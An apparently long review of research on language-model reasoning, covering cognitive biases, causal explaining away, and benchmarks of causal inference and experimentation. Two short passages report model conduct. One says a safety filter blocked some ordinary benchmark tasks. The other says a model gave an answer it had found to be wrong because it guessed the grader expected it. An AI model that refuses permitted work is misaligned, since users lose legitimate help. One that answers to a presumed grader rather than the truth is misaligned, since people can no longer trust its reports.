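| Bias | Usual human tendency | Average score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards an arbitrary number | +0.163 | 0.037 |
| Framing | Choices depend on whether outcomes appear as gains or losses | −0.336 | 0.010 |
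| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | 0.256 |
| Confirmation bias | Evidence for an existing view gets more weight | −0.139 | 0.227 |
| Escalation of commitment | Past investment encourages persisting with a failing plan | −0.070 | 0.197 |
| Availability | Things that come to mind easily seem more common | −0.035 | 0.256 |

All seven models showed anchoring in the human direction, by about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. All seven had average scores in the opposite direction for framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation. Only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable, because the study had just five scenarios per bias. Repeating those scenarios hundreds of times gives precise results for them but can't show whether other scenarios about the same bias would give similar results. Loss aversion has the largest average in the table,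 but its 95 percent interval runs from −0.914 to +0.031 because its five scenarios gave such different results.

A model whose answers shift in the opposite direction from people's still breaks the norm, because the norm is that the manipulation should make no difference. For example, if a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients, the other 400 will die, and a reasoner should rate the treatment equally under either description. Rating it lower or higher when the description mentions deaths is a response to the wording. A model with a framing score of −0.336 is therefore as far from the norm as a person with a score of +0.336, and a test for only the human bias would not detect the model's error.

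This argument holds only if the two versions of a scenario contain the same relevant information. Kraishan says they do, but also suggests that a reasoner who maximises expected value would produce the loss aversion result. Such a reasoner would score 0 if the versions differed only in irrelevant ways. If the suggestion is right, the versions differ in something relevant, and the large negative score may not be an error.

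More thinking did not reliably reduce the size of the shifts in any model. Reasoning models scored 0.031 worse on average than their non-reasoning counterparts, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The models and the amounts of thinking were modest by late 2026 standards, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning. But Potash's results for newer models also suggest that more reasoning doesn't make answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent and used only 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, compared with 4,400 to 16,900 for several less coherent models. When different wordings of a question led the same model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent.

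These findings are compatible with the large benefits of reasoning in the protein and button experiments. In those experiments, the model had all the numbers it needed and failed mainly because it did not do the calculation, which extra tokens make possible. In a management scenario, there may be no calculation that would reveal the influence of an irrelevant number. Telling models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five of Kraishan's scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

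Results on anchoring also depend on the model's confidence and the test's design. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident in a wrong answer and give in to one when they are unsure of a right answer. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different questions, anchors, prompts and rules for excluding outliers to make 2,430 versions of an anchoring test. The aim was to illustrate how such choices can lead researchers to opposite conclusions about whether models show the bias.

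## Causal judgements from a described situation

The laws of probability do not distinguish causes from effects. Rain and wet grass each make the other more probable, although wet grass does not cause rain. In the simplest experiments on causal reasoning, researchers therefore state what causes what in a few sentences and then ask about a particular case. This avoids the harder problem of estimating causal effects from data.

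### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Judea Pearl developed the method in the 1980s, and psychologists and economists have since used it to study how people reason. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes three basic shapes. In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. In a fork, one cause has two effects, as when jogging makes people both fitter and lighter. In a common-effect graph, two causes have the same effect.

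Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is also an assumption. The graph implies that once you know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can provide more information about it. If jogging were the only link between fitness and weight loss, and you already knew whether someone jogs, knowing their fitness would not help you predict their weight loss.

In the common-effect graph, by contrast, unrelated causes can become related once their effect is known. Suppose a university admits students either for their ability or because their parents donate money, and that ability and family wealth are unrelated in the population. Knowing whether a randomly chosen person has rich parents then doesn't help predict that person's ability. Among the university's students, having rich parents is evidence of lower ability, because a student with rich parents may not have needed ability to get in. This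 is called explaining away, which means lowering belief in one cause of an observed effect after learning that another cause was present.

If two causes of an effect are independent, learning about one should therefore not change a reasoner's belief in the other before the reasoner observes the effect. Once the reasoner has observed it, learning that one cause was present should make the other less probable.

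### How much explaining away is correct

The graph determines the direction of these changes but not their size. For that, researchers usually assume a formula called noisy-OR. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, illustrate it with an invented disease that several species of mosquito transmit. Each infected bite has its own chance of causing the disease, and that chance doesn't depend on whether another species has also bitten. A person escapes only if every bite fails to infect them and nothing else does either. For two causes,

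P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*₁*c*₁)(1 − *m*₂*c*₂),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are 1 for a cause that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The strengths *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the chances that each cause produces the effect by itself. The background *b*, also called the leak, is the chance that the effect occurs with neither cause present, and it stands for all the causes nobody has mentioned.

The table works this out for two causes, A and B, that are each present half the time.

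| | Strengths 0.8, background 0.1 | Strengths 0.5, background 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the effect with neither cause | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| With one cause | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| With both causes | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Belief in A after the effect, if B was absent | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| If nothing is known about B | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| If B was present | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The beliefs come from Bayes' rule. With strong causes and B absent, the effect has probability 0.82 if A was present and 0.10 if it wasn't, so belief in A is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10), or 0.89. With B present, the two probabilities are 0.964 and 0.82, and belief in A is 0.54. Learning that B was present rather than absent therefore lowers belief in A by 0.35. With weaker causes and a larger background, it lowers belief in A by only about 0.12, because the effect could easily have come from something else. Weak explaining away, on its own, can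 therefore be exactly right for someone who expects unmentioned causes.

Most of the 0.35 difference comes from the case where B was absent. Starting from 0.66, belief in A rises by 0.23 if B was absent and falls by 0.12 if B was present. Strictly, only the fall counts as explaining away, but the experiments on language models measure the whole difference.

Noisy-OR implies that the causes stay independent when the effect is known not to have occurred. The probability that the effect does not occur is a product with a separate factor for each cause, so learning about one cause does not change the probability of the other. Cruz and colleagues consider this case especially useful for testing whether people think of the causes as acting separately.

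They also note that noisy-OR is sometimes the wrong norm, because real causes can strengthen or inhibit each other. Explaining away requires each cause to matter less when the other is present. Suppose instead that A and B together produce the effect 80 percent of the time, neither produces it alone, and background causes produce it 10 percent of the time. If the effect has occurred, learning that B was present rather than absent raises belief in A from 0.50 to 0.89.

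In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Richards, Gopnik and Precup (2026) let adults experiment with objects to find out which ones activated a machine. The adults needed more tests to discover the rule when two objects had to act together than when either was enough. Some leading language models came close to human accuracy at inferring the rule, but they often chose less efficient tests and showed a similar gap between the two kinds of rule.

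### The human baseline

People do explain away. In a 1995 experiment by Michael Morris and Richard Larrick, people read an essay supporting Fidel Castro and were told there was a 50 percent chance that its author had chosen which side to take. Otherwise, the side had been assigned at random. When readers learned that it had been assigned, they became much less confident that the author favoured Castro. But Ambuehl and colleagues report that across many experiments, people usually adjust less than Bayes' rule requires, and sometimes not at all. People also tend to treat independent causes as if they were positively correlated.

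Both tendencies appear in an experiment that Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published in 2017, which is now the main baseline for language models. Forty-eight students at New York University studied an invented causal system about society, the economy or the weather. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each caused high social mobility. The students learned the material, took a test on it, and then answered eleven questions by moving a slider between 0 and 100. A diagram of the causal graph stayed on the screen.

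Three of the questions asked how likely the effect was, given neither cause, one cause or both. The other eight asked how likely one cause was. In two of these, the student knew only whether the other cause was present. The effect was present in three of the remaining six and absent in the other three. The experimenters chose unfamiliar topics and reversed the direction of the variables for some students, so that real-world knowledge would have little influence on the average answer.

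The students read only descriptions and had no data from which to learn how strong the causes were. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, failures of explaining away seem more common when people read about probabilities than when they learn them from experience. So a model that does better than these students has outperformed people in a setting that doesn't suit them.

### From four models to more than twenty

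In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave the eleven questions to four models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did the opposite, judging one cause more likely when the other was present. They also violated independence more than the students did, as if they were judging only which things tend to occur together.

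*Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) extended the test to more than twenty models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt contained the whole causal story and one question. The models either gave only a number or thought step by step before answering. Some prompts replaced the variable names with random ten-character strings. Others included irrelevant text, either dummy Latin or sentences from another story. Combining these choices gave eight conditions, but the students had seen only the original stories.

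Every model passed the simplest check, rating the effect as more likely when more causes were present. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) reports that 24 of 30 models explained away more than the students, whose measured difference was 0.09, and that only three showed no explaining away. These totals count GPT-5 models separately at each level of reasoning effort. Dettki also fitted the noisy-OR formula to each model's answers. The models that explained away strongly and respected independence had fitted backgrounds between 0 and 0.1 and strengths between 0.75 and 0.99. If each cause is present half the time, these values imply a difference between 0.34 and 0.50, roughly four to six times the students'.

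Most models also treated the causes as independent when nothing was known about the effect, but eight did not when they had to answer with a number alone. Step-by-step reasoning brought most of these eight closer to independence, though it made a few models worse, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also produced explaining away in some models that had lacked it, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but slightly weakened it in GPT-4o and o3-mini.

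The reasoning also made weaker models agree more with people. The rank correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and the students' rose from 0.34 to 0.85, about as high as any model reached. But a rank correlation mostly reflects the large differences between questions, such as whether the effect had occurred, so it can be high even when a model shares neither of the human biases.

### Stated rules and irrelevant text

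Dettki and colleagues summarise each model's style with an index, the average of the two fitted strengths minus the fitted background:

index = (*m*₁ + *m*₂)/2 − *b*.

A reasoner who thinks that the stated causes always work and that nothing else produces the effect scores 1. The two columns of the table above would score 0.7 and 0.2. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to 1 in every condition. A few models scored lower than the students on the original stories when answering directly, but reasoning step by step raised their scores to the human level or slightly above it.

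Replacing the variables' names with random strings changed the answers less than adding irrelevant text did, which is evidence against the idea that the models just recall facts about cities or interest rates. The 2025 study had found a larger effect of subject matter. Its fitted strengths for the two causes differed by at least 0.45 in every model but by only 0.12 in the average student, on a scale from −3 to 3. The later study found no significant differences between economics, weather and sociology within any model. However, it compared all of a model's answers in one subject with all its answers in another, so differences in opposite directions on different questions could have cancelled out.

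Irrelevant text made the answers of many models less consistent, especially when the variables also had meaningless names. Violations of independence became more common, but remained less common than in people. Step-by-step reasoning restored much of the lost consistency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed in any of the eight conditions. No students saw the prompts with irrelevant text, so the results can't show whether people are more or less distractible than the models. Andrews and Sarkar similarly found that a remark about coffee can disturb a model's probabilities.

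### "More normative than people" without correct answers

None of the eleven questions has a correct numerical answer, because the stories don't specify how common the causes are, how strong they are or how often the effect occurs without them. *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models* (Dettki, 2025), the thesis on which much of this work is based, therefore calls a reasoner normative if the noisy-OR formula closely reproduces its answers for some set of values.

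Much like coherence, this tests whether the answers fit together, and it has a similar weakness. Someone who ignored all the evidence and answered 50 to every question would pass perfectly, because setting the background to 0.5, both strengths to 0 and the probability of each cause to 0.5 reproduces every answer. The test can also fail a reasonable person who thinks the causes interact, because noisy-OR doesn't allow for that.

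The typical model was no better than people by this standard. Dettki fitted the formula to the answers to ten of the eleven questions, used it to predict the remaining answer, and repeated this for each question. The predictions accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the human answers. The median for models was 93 percent when they answered directly and 94 percent with step-by-step reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99 percent. The human figure may overstate how consistent individuals are, since it appears to rest on averages over students, which smooth out inconsistencies.

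The case for calling the models more normative than people therefore depends on the two signatures. Explaining away is the weaker evidence of the two, because more of it is not always better. A difference of 0.40, for example, is too large for someone who assumes the weaker causes and larger background in the table's second column. Unless a model's other answers contradict these assumptions, a score above the human level shows only that the model treats the stated causes as stronger, or the background as smaller, than people do.

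The students' answers show some sign of such a contradiction. Dettki and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula similar to noisy-OR to each student's answers. The average fitted values imply a difference of about 0.18, twice the 0.09 that the students showed. The comparison is rough because average values need not describe any single student, but it suggests that the students explained away less than their other answers required.

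Independence seems a firmer test because it doesn't depend on the strengths or the background, but the prompts leave open whether the causes tend to occur together. They specify only that each cause "can bring about the effect independently", which describes how the causes act. Someone might reasonably suspect, for example, that highly urbanised societies are also less religious. The reversed versions should cancel out most assumptions of that kind, and Ambuehl and colleagues cite work by Rehder in which people made the same error with abstract variables. Neither precaution would remove a more general suspicion that listed causes share a hidden cause.

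That suspicion would also weaken explaining away. Suppose that each of the strong causes from the table is present 60 percent of the time when the other is present and 40 percent of the time when it is absent. If the effect occurs, the probability of A is 0.85 when B is absent and 0.64 when B is present. The difference has fallen from 0.35 to 0.21 without any mistake in probability. Adding one node to the experimenter's causal graph can therefore produce both human "biases."

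Rehder and Zachary Davis have proposed another explanation, in which the biases really are errors. In their account, people imagine a few possible situations, starting from one where everything is present or everything is absent and changing one thing at a time. Because they take only a few steps, they give these extreme situations too much weight, so the causes seem correlated. The 2025 study found that this account fitted the students' judgements slightly better than an exact calculation did. It also improved the fit for three of the four models, but not for GPT-4o. Ambuehl and colleagues know of no account widely thought to explain all the human results.

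### Causes nobody mentioned

The models' strict reading would be a serious weakness wherever unmentioned causes are common. Suppose a burglary or an earthquake can each set off an alarm, each has a 1 percent chance of having happened, and each triggers the alarm 80 percent of the time. The alarm sounds, and there was no earthquake. With a background of zero, a burglary is certain. If the alarm also has a 10 percent chance of sounding for some other reason, the probability of a burglary is only about 8 percent:

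(0.01 × 0.82) / (0.01 × 0.82 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.076.

The rarer the stated causes, the more the answer depends on the background. This danger doesn't show up in the experiments, because the fitted probabilities of the causes were near the middle of the scale. A doctor considering two rare diseases, or an engineer with a list of two known faults, faces a situation closer to the alarm example.

Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't say whether to ignore unmentioned causes, and that this could explain part of the difference between models and people. It is reasonable to read the story either as a complete description or as a description of part of the world. The models' preference for treating it as complete resembles the formalist bias of reasoning models, which also stay close to what a text strictly states. An obvious next experiment is to tell models to allow for other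 causes and see whether the weight they give to background causes rises by a sensible amount.

A related experiment in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) used participants' comments to introduce considerations missing from the original description, so a reasoner had to add new variables and arrows to the graph. Language models alone predicted people's judgements much less well than a system that used a language model to write a small probabilistic model for each situation and then calculated from it. The gap was largest in this experiment. The researchers measured agreement with people rather than correctness.

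## Causal effects from data, and counterfactuals

The stories in those experiments described what caused what, but not how strongly. Analysts usually have to estimate the size of an effect from records of what happened. They also have to recognise when no number of such records would be enough to estimate it.

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about which things tend to occur together, such as how often treated patients recover. Intervention questions are about what would happen if someone acted, such as how many patients would recover if doctors treated all of them. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it.

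The association between two variables can have the opposite sign from the effect of intervening on one of them. Suppose half of a hospital's 1,000 patients are severe cases, and doctors treat 80 percent of the severe cases and 20 percent of the mild ones.

| | Recovered, treated | Recovered, untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
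| All patients | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

The recovery rate is 14 points lower for treated patients overall, but 10 points higher among both the severe and the mild cases. The overall comparison is misleading because most treated patients are severe cases, who recover less often with or without treatment. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome.

Adjusting for severity removes the distortion. It weights each group by its share of all patients, rather than by its share of the treated or the untreated. In Pearl's notation, "do" marks an intervention:

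P(recovery, do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.70

P(recovery, do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60

Treating everyone would therefore raise recovery by 10 points. This is correct only if severity is the sole confounder, which the table can't confirm.

Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Of 100 severe cases, 50 would recover with treatment and 40 without it. If those 40 are all among the 50, then 80 percent of the patients who recover with treatment would have recovered anyway. But the 40 could all be patients who recover only if untreated, and then none of the 50 would have recovered without treatment. A trial would give the same two recovery rates in both cases. Distinguishing them requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations saying how each variable is produced by its causes and by chance. To answer a counterfactual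 question, a reasoner keeps the chance factors in a case as they were, changes the treatment and recalculates the outcome.

### When more data would not help

If nobody had recorded severity, the hospital would have only the bottom row of the table. A harmful treatment given at random could have produced the same figures as a helpful one given mostly to severe cases. Data from more patients would make the estimates of 58 and 72 percent more precise but wouldn't rule out either explanation. A causal effect is identifiable if someone who knows the causal graph can compute it from observational data. The effect here is not identifiable, so the correct response is to decline to give a number.

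An unrecorded confounder doesn't always have this result. Suppose a drug works only by lowering blood pressure. Severity affects who gets the drug and who recovers, but it affects blood pressure only through the drug. If the drug raises the share of patients with normal pressure by 50 points, and normal pressure raises the recovery rate by 20 points among both treated and untreated patients, then the drug raises the recovery rate by 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 points. Pearl calls the condition that permits this calculation the front-door criterion.

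Another approach uses an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment but is otherwise unconnected with the outcome. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, give the example of a subsidy for irrigation. Farmers irrigate if the subsidy is large enough and their soil is permeable. Irrigation increases erosion, permeable soil reduces it, and nobody has measured permeability. Comparing farms with larger and smaller subsidies can reveal the effect of irrigation on farms that irrigate because of the subsidy. But farms with impermeable soil never irrigate, so the data contain no information about the effect there. The average effect over all farms is therefore not identifiable, although a statistics program will still output an estimate.

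### The causal parrot charge

In 2023, Zečević and colleagues argued that language models are "causal parrots". On this view, a model that correctly answers that altitude affects temperature, and not the other way round, is repeating a fact from its training text without reasoning about causes. Questions about familiar facts can't test this claim, because a model that only repeats its training text would give the same answers as one that reasons about causes.

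Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate recall from reasoning by writing questions about news published after the training data of four models ended. All four, including Claude 3 Opus, did worse on these than on older causal questions. But the harder set of new questions deliberately included misleading false causes, which could also explain the drop. Chi and colleagues also argue that predicting each word from the words before it captures the order of a sentence, which often mentions an effect before its cause. This argument is weak because a model that has read the whole passage has access to both the cause and the effect.

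Two earlier benchmarks relied less on memory. CLadder, from 2023, computed its answers from small causal models and covered all three of Pearl's levels, but its prompts supplied the probabilities needed and every question had an answer. Corr2Cause listed which of several lettered variables were correlated, and the model had to judge whether a causal claim followed. Language models of the time did little better than chance on this task. Models trained on it did well until researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

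In more recent tests, a program makes up a causal graph and generates data from hidden equations, so no existing text contains the answer. A model that could only repeat causal statements would have to guess. The tests still can't rule out that a model is instead repeating rules about methods, such as "an instrument identifies the effect", without checking whether they apply.

### How CausalDS generates and grades its questions

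CausalDS, first released in July 2026 and later updated, generates what Leban and colleagues call scenes. A program starts from a standard graph, such as one with a confounder or an instrument, and sometimes attaches one or two smaller graphs. A language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a story about them. Further checks look for names that suggest an arrow missing from the graph and for stories that leave out a cause. The program then gives each variable an equation and generates a table of data. In many scenes it replaces some variables with noisy measurements and provides the true values for only a small share of the rows.

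The model being tested works as an agent that can run commands and write code but has no internet access. It gets the story, the data and a question. It may have to name the variables to adjust for, or give the sign of an effect, its size, or an interval that should contain the true effect 95 percent of the time. A program grades the answer against the hidden equations. Established algorithms determine from the graph whether the effect is identifiable, and if it isn't, the only correct answer is to decline.

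Twelve models each took two exams three times. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in proportions based partly on published causal studies, and the hard exam has 200. Reading the causal graph from the story was very easy for all the models, with perfect answers in 606 of 612 attempts on the realistic exam. They differed much more in judging what the graph allows them to conclude. The table shows pass rates in percent for eight of them.

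| Model | Realistic exam | Instrument tasks, hard exam | Front-door tasks, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4 | 56.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7 | 30.3 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5 | 83.3 | 35.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6 | 77.3 | 83.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7 | 39.4 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2 | 37.9 | 4.2 |

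GPT-6 Astra's 96 percent covers only the 34 tasks with a right or wrong answer. The other 66 require numbers, graphs or sets of variables as answers. With so few tasks, a different sample could plausibly have given anything from 84 to 99 percent. Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam is lower partly because its provider's safety filter blocked some tasks.

### Claiming too much and refusing too much

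The most common reasoning error, claiming an effect that is not identifiable, accounted for 59 percent of wrong answers on tasks graded right or wrong. Most of these errors involved an instrumental variable. On the realistic exam, pass rates for instrumental-variable tasks ranged from 31 percent for Kimi K3 to 95 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

Leban and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models in the irrigation scene. All six read the graph correctly and recognized that no adjustment would work. Four then concluded that the subsidy identified the average effect. Kimi K2.6 had worked out that it did not, but wrote that "the question likely comes from a course or dataset" with a simpler expected answer. Claude Opus 4.8 relied on an assumption of linearity that it wrongly attributed to the story. Gemini 3.1 Pro started with the same mistake but corrected it as it reasoned.

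Opus 4.8's answer is the most defensible of the four. If irrigation added the same amount of erosion on every farm, the subsidy would identify the average effect, and applied researchers often make assumptions of this kind. Causal conclusions should rest on stated assumptions, so a good answer would be that the effect is identifiable only if it is the same on every farm, but the grader cannot accept a conditional answer.

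The opposite error, refusing a question that the data can answer, made up 19 percent of the wrong answers and was concentrated on front-door tasks. Models typically identified the unrecorded confounder but did not check whether the treatment worked through something measurable. The average pass rate on front-door tasks in the hard exam was 41 percent, compared with 87 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

The 41 percent figure makes refusals look more common than they were. When a model gives a number for an identifiable effect, the grader measures the error and leaves the task out of the pass rate, but when a model refuses, the grader counts a failure. Across the whole hard exam, even Gemma 4 26B refused only about 14 of the 144 tasks with identifiable effects.

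Comparing scores on the instrument and front-door tasks shows whether a model can tell when an effect is identifiable. None of the instrument effects in the hard exam was identifiable, so a model that always declined would score 100 percent on those tasks and 0 on the front-door ones. GPT-5.5 scored 82 percent on the instrument tasks and 16 percent on the front-door tasks, so it leans towards declining. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 30 and 61 percent, leans towards claiming an effect. A similar lean towards "yes" or "no" distorted the tests of words like "probably". GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored at least 77 percent on both kinds of task, which a model could not do by favouring one answer regardless of the task.

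Not all language models have this weakness, therefore, and it has largely disappeared in some newer ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 71 points higher than GPT-5.5 on front-door tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 56 points higher than Opus 4.8. But Kimi K3 did worse than the older Kimi K2.6 on the whole hard exam, with a pass rate of 64 percent, down from 78.5 percent.

Questions at the counterfactual level were no harder than the others. On the realistic exam, models did better on them than on questions of association, partly because many were only about whether a counterfactual quantity was identifiable. Pearl's levels rank questions by how much a reasoner must know about the causes, which need not match how hard the questions are for a model.

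### Estimates that are too confident

The newer models still understate the uncertainty in their estimates. Across both exams, the 95 percent intervals contained the true effect only 39 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's did so 46 percent of the time. In 72 percent of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow. These intervals would typically have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true effect.

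Noisy measurements explain much of the problem. The intervals contained the true effect 79 percent of the time when the data were clean and 29 percent when the noise was worst. The models usually detected the noise and used the rows with true values to correct for it, but underestimated the remaining uncertainty. Rerunning a model's code would reproduce such an interval without showing that it is too narrow.

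GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on the hard exam but ranked fourth on the overall score, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because its intervals were worse.

### Choosing experiments and acting on them

CausalDS gives the model the data, but *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that makes agents gather their own evidence. In the main test, the output of a greenhouse, data centre or similar system has fallen, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. In each experiment, it can either measure 400 units as they run or change any combination of about 25 controls on a new batch of 400. The names are realistic, but a program assigns the causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is an unreliable guide.

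Chen and colleagues score a fix by running it on the hidden equations:

benefit = (result with the fix − result with no fix) / (result with the best fix found − result with no fix).

The repair counts as accepted only if the fix scores at least 0.9 and the agent gives a mostly correct account of the causes, including which signals merely correlate with the failure.

GPT-6 Astra's repairs were accepted in 43 percent of 54 test systems, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17 percent. Repairs from Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were accepted in less than 4 percent. When agents tried a fix that worked, they recommended it 95 percent of the time, but they explained it correctly in only 55 percent of those cases.

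Most failures came earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 tested the controls that mattered, in the direction that helps, in only 44 percent of systems. The GPT-6 models did so in almost 90 percent but tried a working fix in only about half, usually because they missed the right dose or a second control. The data can mislead an agent about which controls to test and in which direction, since confounding can reverse a correlation and a filtered record can make unrelated causes look related, as in explaining away. In the button game, too, reasoning improved the models' use of evidence more than their choice of which evidence to gather.

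No model fixed more than 6 percent of the systems with two independent causes, where repairing only one cause leaves much of the loss in place. Nor did any model fix more than 6 percent of the systems in which a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another.

A simple script found a working fix in about half of the systems, close to the rate of the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. The script ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and tested the top ones. It used correlation only to decide what to test, so it didn't violate the norm against inferring causes from correlations. But it was poor at explaining the causes. It also had an advantage over the agents because it kept all its data, while they saw only their latest result and their own notes and had to write code to retrieve older data. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41 percent in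 its first run to 56 percent.

Models did much better when the question specified what to compare. In a companion test, nine of 17 models answered at least 96 percent of simple causal and probability questions correctly in their best set-up. On harder questions, such as choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group, the best result was 94 percent. The same models answered 38 to 58 percent of a larger set of such questions correctly without seeing any data. Models can therefore get many of these questions right by guessing from the story alone, so only scores well above that range are evidence that a model used its experiments.

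### Open-ended "what if" questions

Many counterfactual questions come without equations for working out the answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions from sources including Quora, an alternate history forum and the *xkcd What If* site. Their benchmark, WhatIfBench, was released in August 2026. A question of this type is what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Such questions have many reasonable answers, so Wang and colleagues score the explanation instead of comparing the outcome with an answer key.

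GPT-5.4 scores each answer in two ways. It breaks the answer into claims and the links between them, then checks whether the text explicitly supports each causal link. It also grades the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer keeps to the premise and explains the important mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two results on a 100-point scale.

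GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. GLM-5.1 scored lowest, at 52.0. The typical fault in weak answers was stating a consequence without explaining how it would come about. Straying from the premise was less common, and GPT-5.5 did it in only 14.5 percent of its weak answers.

The ranking seems fairly reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 rescored every answer and put the models in the same order, so having a judge from its own family probably does not explain why GPT-5.5 came first. The scores also agreed well with human ratings (correlation 0.83), though not as well as the human raters agreed with one another (0.94).

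It is less clear what a score of 65 means. The check on links tests whether the answer states a connection, not whether the connection is true, so an explicit but false history could score well. The judge is also instructed to reject a link unless the text clearly supports it, and to choose the lower grade when in doubt. Human auditors found about 90 percent of the extracted links valid, while GPT-5.4 accepted only 54 to 66 percent of the causal ones. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect the judge's strictness rather than gaps in the models' reasoning. Wang and colleagues did not score any answers written by people, so nobody knows whether a good historian or engineer would score much higher than 65.

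## How training and internal computation lead from premises to an answer

Researchers have studied how models get from premises to an answer by examining what training rewards and what happens inside a model as it works.

### What predicting text rewards

A base model, which has learned only to predict text, favours valid conclusions only as far as writers do. Good text also contains bad reasoning, often on purpose. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, found passages in a training corpus that teach the reader by demonstrating a "common mistake" in applying supply and demand and a wrong solution to a Bayesian inference problem. A base model that has learned from such pages might answer a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. A grading program that checks only the first letter would count this as a failure of reasoning.

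Chan and colleagues argue that a base model could produce valid conclusions without using logic. They imagine a model with only two circuits, which are small sets of network components that together produce some behaviour. Researchers had already found both circuits in real models. One completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary", by finding the names in the text, suppressing the one that has appeared twice and producing the other. The other circuit copies earlier text, so if "Potter" followed "Harry" before, it predicts "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears.

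If the text gives two premises about Ann and Sam and then "Therefore", the name circuit picks the name that has appeared only once. The copying circuit repeats the words that followed that name.

| Premises | Output of the two circuits | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| If Ann had lunch, Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Either Ann had lunch or Sam made dinner. Ann did not have lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
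| If Ann had lunch, Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |
| Either Ann had lunch or Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |

On this account the valid outputs are not reasoning. The invalid ones are not fallacies either, because nothing in the model aims at validity.

Chan and colleagues tested whether real base models behave like this. They gave 13 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, 7,600 prompts with the valid form in the table's top row and 7,600 with the invalid form "if A then B; B; therefore". Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds exactly as the two circuits would. The few exceptions, notably a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, tended to write garbled conclusions instead, for example that Ann had dinner.

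The experiment is weaker evidence for copying than it looks, because Chan and colleagues did not examine the 13 models' activations and chose an invalid form that people often accept too, especially when they read "if" as "if and only if". A model that had learned to reason as people do, fallacies included, could give the same answers. A better test would use premises for which copying and human habit lead to different answers. From "If Ann had lunch, Sam made dinner" and "Sam did not make dinner", the two circuits would produce "Ann had lunch", a conclusion few people would draw and the opposite of the valid one.

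### Models trained to give correct answers

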